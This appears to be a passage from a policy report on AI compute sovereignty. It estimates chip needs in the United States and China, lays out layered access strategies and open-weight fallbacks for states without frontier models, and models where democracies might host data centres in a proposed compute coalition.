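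As a rough calculation, suppose 150 million American workers each used 50,000 tokens a day, like the military staff in the earlier example, all during the same eight hours. They would need between 300,000 and 1.8 million chips, or at most 15 percent of the American stock. The same use by 700 million workers, a little less than China's workforce, would require between 1.4 million and 8.4 million chips, and China has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. Many Chinese workers are in farming or construction and would use less. Even so, China could run out of capacity while providing a modest assistant across its economy, whereas the United States would run out only if people gave AI much longer and harder jobs.

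Ding's ranking therefore fits the United States best. Most American firms have access to more capacity than they know how to use, and a few very heavy users cause the shortage. China would soon need more chips if its government succeeded in speeding up adoption.

### A layered strategy for states that produce no frontier model

Most states have neither a frontier model nor a large stock of chips. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United States and China hold about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI and produced all 50 top-ranked models. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and a single large training run may cost over $1 billion by 2027. A state could afford to build a model as good as last year's, because the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. But Woodward and Rogoyski see no state besides the United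 States and China on a credible path to independence at the frontier.

A strategy proposed in August 2026 has several layers, so that a state can fall back on another if one fails. Governments should first try to secure guaranteed access to foreign models, much as they secure supplies of energy or arms. A good agreement would include published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and compensation if the supplier breaks it.

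States may not believe such promises. For years, until 2000, the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and it kept the power to deny the signal afterward. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite being allied with Washington. The June 2026 order withdrawing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave allies more reason for doubt. Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a summary of an expert workshop that month, concludes that without trust a promise matters less than leverage, such as scarce minerals, cheap energy or a large market. A state may be able to use its leverage only once, because suppliers would then look elsewhere.

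Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want important organisations to have at least two suppliers, preferably one from each producer country, and an open-weight model in reserve. They should practise switching to the reserve regularly. The state would run it on its own machines, and would also pay for adapting models, testing them and training people. These are the costs they estimate:

| What the state buys | Rough cost | What it protects against |
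|---|---|---|
| Domestic machines that run open or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing access to a foreign model |
| Legal control of data and the power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal and administrative | Foreigners seeing sensitive data |
| Open models adapted to national languages and needs | Less than $10 million per model | Neglect by foreign developers |
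| Independent testing and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use AI |

Small states can share the cost of computing hardware. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each, and the United Arab Emirates has paid for a supercomputer in India that uses American chips. Partners would need to agree beforehand on who gets priority in an emergency, since they may all lose access to the same foreign model at the same time.

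Woodward and Rogoyski would spend on basic cyber security before training any model, because most attackers still get in through unpatched systems and weak passwords. They also recommend paying to teach AI skills and to keep trained people in the country. Skilled staff may matter most for the economy too, since human effort was what limited output in software.

The United Kingdom already follows much of this plan. It has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, and its AI Security Institute can test the models the country depends on. But its main AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

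### What a state needs besides the weights

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government with its own copy of a model's weights has a capability that no supplier can take away. That is true of the file itself, which is a good reason to download open models while they are available. Woodward and Rogoyski advise storing the weights locally, because a government could close a download site as easily as a developer's service. In July, Washington considered restricting Chinese open models, so even models that are free today could become unavailable.

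They add that weights are "necessary but not sufficient", because the state also needs machines to run them on. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to serve Kimi K3. At the $1.78 per chip-hour given earlier, renting 64 H100s would cost about $1 million a year. That is cheap for a government, but by most estimates the chips would support only a few hundred AI workers.

At the same rate, $100 million a year would pay for about 6,400 H100s. At the low estimate of three AI workers per chip, these chips could serve about half a million officials, each using 50,000 tokens in the same eight hours. A state that bought the chips and built the data centre would pay more at the start. Still, the sum is within the range that Woodward and Rogoyski give, so most middle-sized countries could afford a fallback that supports their government and essential services, but not the whole economy.

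The fallback would also be worse than the service it replaced. Open models trail the best closed ones by months, and a stored copy falls further behind every month unless the state can replace it with a newer one. Woodward and Rogoyski think routine defensive work, such as sorting security alerts and reviewing code, does not need a frontier model. The Stanford workshop found that governments often have not worked out which of their uses need one. Governments that have worked this out can limit their spending on guaranteed access to the few tasks that need a frontier model.

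### The Compute Coalition

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a more ambitious plan in which the United States and other democracies form a loose coalition and build data centres in each other's countries. They think America cannot build enough alone because its grid is short of power, local opposition is growing, and some foreign customers need computing nearby or are legally required to keep their data in their own country. They also worry that Gulf monarchies or China will host the data centres if democracies do not.

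To find out what attracts investors, they modelled the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. For each they estimated the costs of construction, equipment and power, the taxes, the time needed to start operating, and the revenue over 12 years. In the United States the data centre was worth about $10 billion to its owner. These changes reduced its value most:

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
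| Opening one year late | $543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| A 20 percent tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60 percent of it | $172 million |

Chips and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80 percent of the investment in a data centre and cost about the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour save little. Electricity costs less than 5 percent of revenue. But every month of delay postpones nearly $200 million in sales. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany.

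They therefore advise governments to speed up permits and grid connections and to avoid subsidies. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first chips in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 by December. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its gigafactories in June 2025, but a year later nobody had started building one.

The model ranks the Emirates first, 3.5 percent ahead of the United States, but it leaves out the war with Iran. A six-month delay with higher insurance and shipping costs would put the Emirates 1.7 percent behind the United States, and a year's delay with still higher costs would put them 7.8 percent behind, in sixth place. Together, the Gulf states generate less than a fifth as much electricity as the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues would still build some data centres there, but would build others in Canada for its hydroelectric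 power, northern Europe for its cool climate and renewable energy, Australia for its sunshine, and India for its fast-growing electricity supply.

These rankings depend on small differences. A 5 percent increase in revenue would raise the value of a data centre by 8.5 percent, more than twice the Emirates' advantage, so an investor's forecast of demand matters more than the choice between the leading countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative, partly because companies keep much of the relevant data secret. More importantly for a host government, the model measures the earnings of the owner, who will often be foreign.

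### Hosting foreign data centres or owning capacity

A data centre that Microsoft builds in Kenya is in Kenya, but Microsoft runs it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that the host does not automatically control the models there and still depends on foreign chips. It can tax the owner, inspect the site and insist that certain data stay in the country. How much protection it gets in a dispute depends on the model as well as the building:

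| Arrangement | Who can stop it | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model used through a foreign service | The developer or its government, within hours | The developer's country |
| A closed model in a foreign-owned data centre at home | The developer can withdraw the model, and the owner can switch off the machines | Both countries |
| Open weights in a foreign-owned data centre at home | The owner, unless the host orders it to continue or takes over the site | Both countries |
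| Open weights on the state's own machines | The state itself; suppliers can refuse new chips, parts and software | Mainly the host's |

The June 2026 withdrawal shows why a local data centre does not protect access to a closed model. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, customers who used Anthropic's models through the big cloud companies lost them at the same time as everyone else, because the legal duty was on Anthropic and not on the cloud companies. They also cite a CNAS index which found that about 70 percent of national AI projects had a foreign partner, usually an American one. Many countries that build data centres to escape American cloud services therefore end up depending on American companies in another way.

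A host state that takes over a foreign data centre in an emergency also needs people who can run it, a copy of an open model and the cooperation of the electricity company. It should arrange all this beforehand and put its rights in the contract. Even then, taking over the site would frighten off other investors, so a threat to do so is believable only in a real crisis.

Hosting a data centre earns a country less than the size of the investment suggests. A 100-megawatt site takes in about $2.4 billion a year, but less than $120 million of that pays for electricity, and most of the spending on equipment goes abroad. The host country's main share is tax. India has offered a 20-year tax holiday to foreign operators that serve customers around the world, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate could save the owner of a 100-megawatt site more than $500 million. India may still gain skills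 and faster service for its companies, but it is giving up much of the direct income.

The coalition would also tie its members more closely to the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, one of whom advised the American commerce secretary until 2025, call American technology, capital and leadership indispensable. They think allies' worries about American reliability are understandable but the alternatives are worse. Participants in the Stanford workshop considered one alternative, in which middle powers would combine their purchasing power to support open models and varied hardware. They expected these states to struggle to agree, and thought Washington might offer some members separate deals to break up the group. A state does not have to choose between the two plans, because it can join the American coalition and still keep open weights and some machines of its own.

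Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a country or group hosting even a few percent of the world's AI computing could gain influence like an oil exporter's, because shutting that capacity down would hurt others. But unlike oil in the ground, chips go out of date. Suppose a host with 5 percent of world capacity seized the machines and suppliers stopped sending new ones. If world capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the host's share would fall to 1.5 percent after one year and below half a percent after two. The host could still use the machines for its own hospitals and ministries, but by then withholding them would do little harm abroad.
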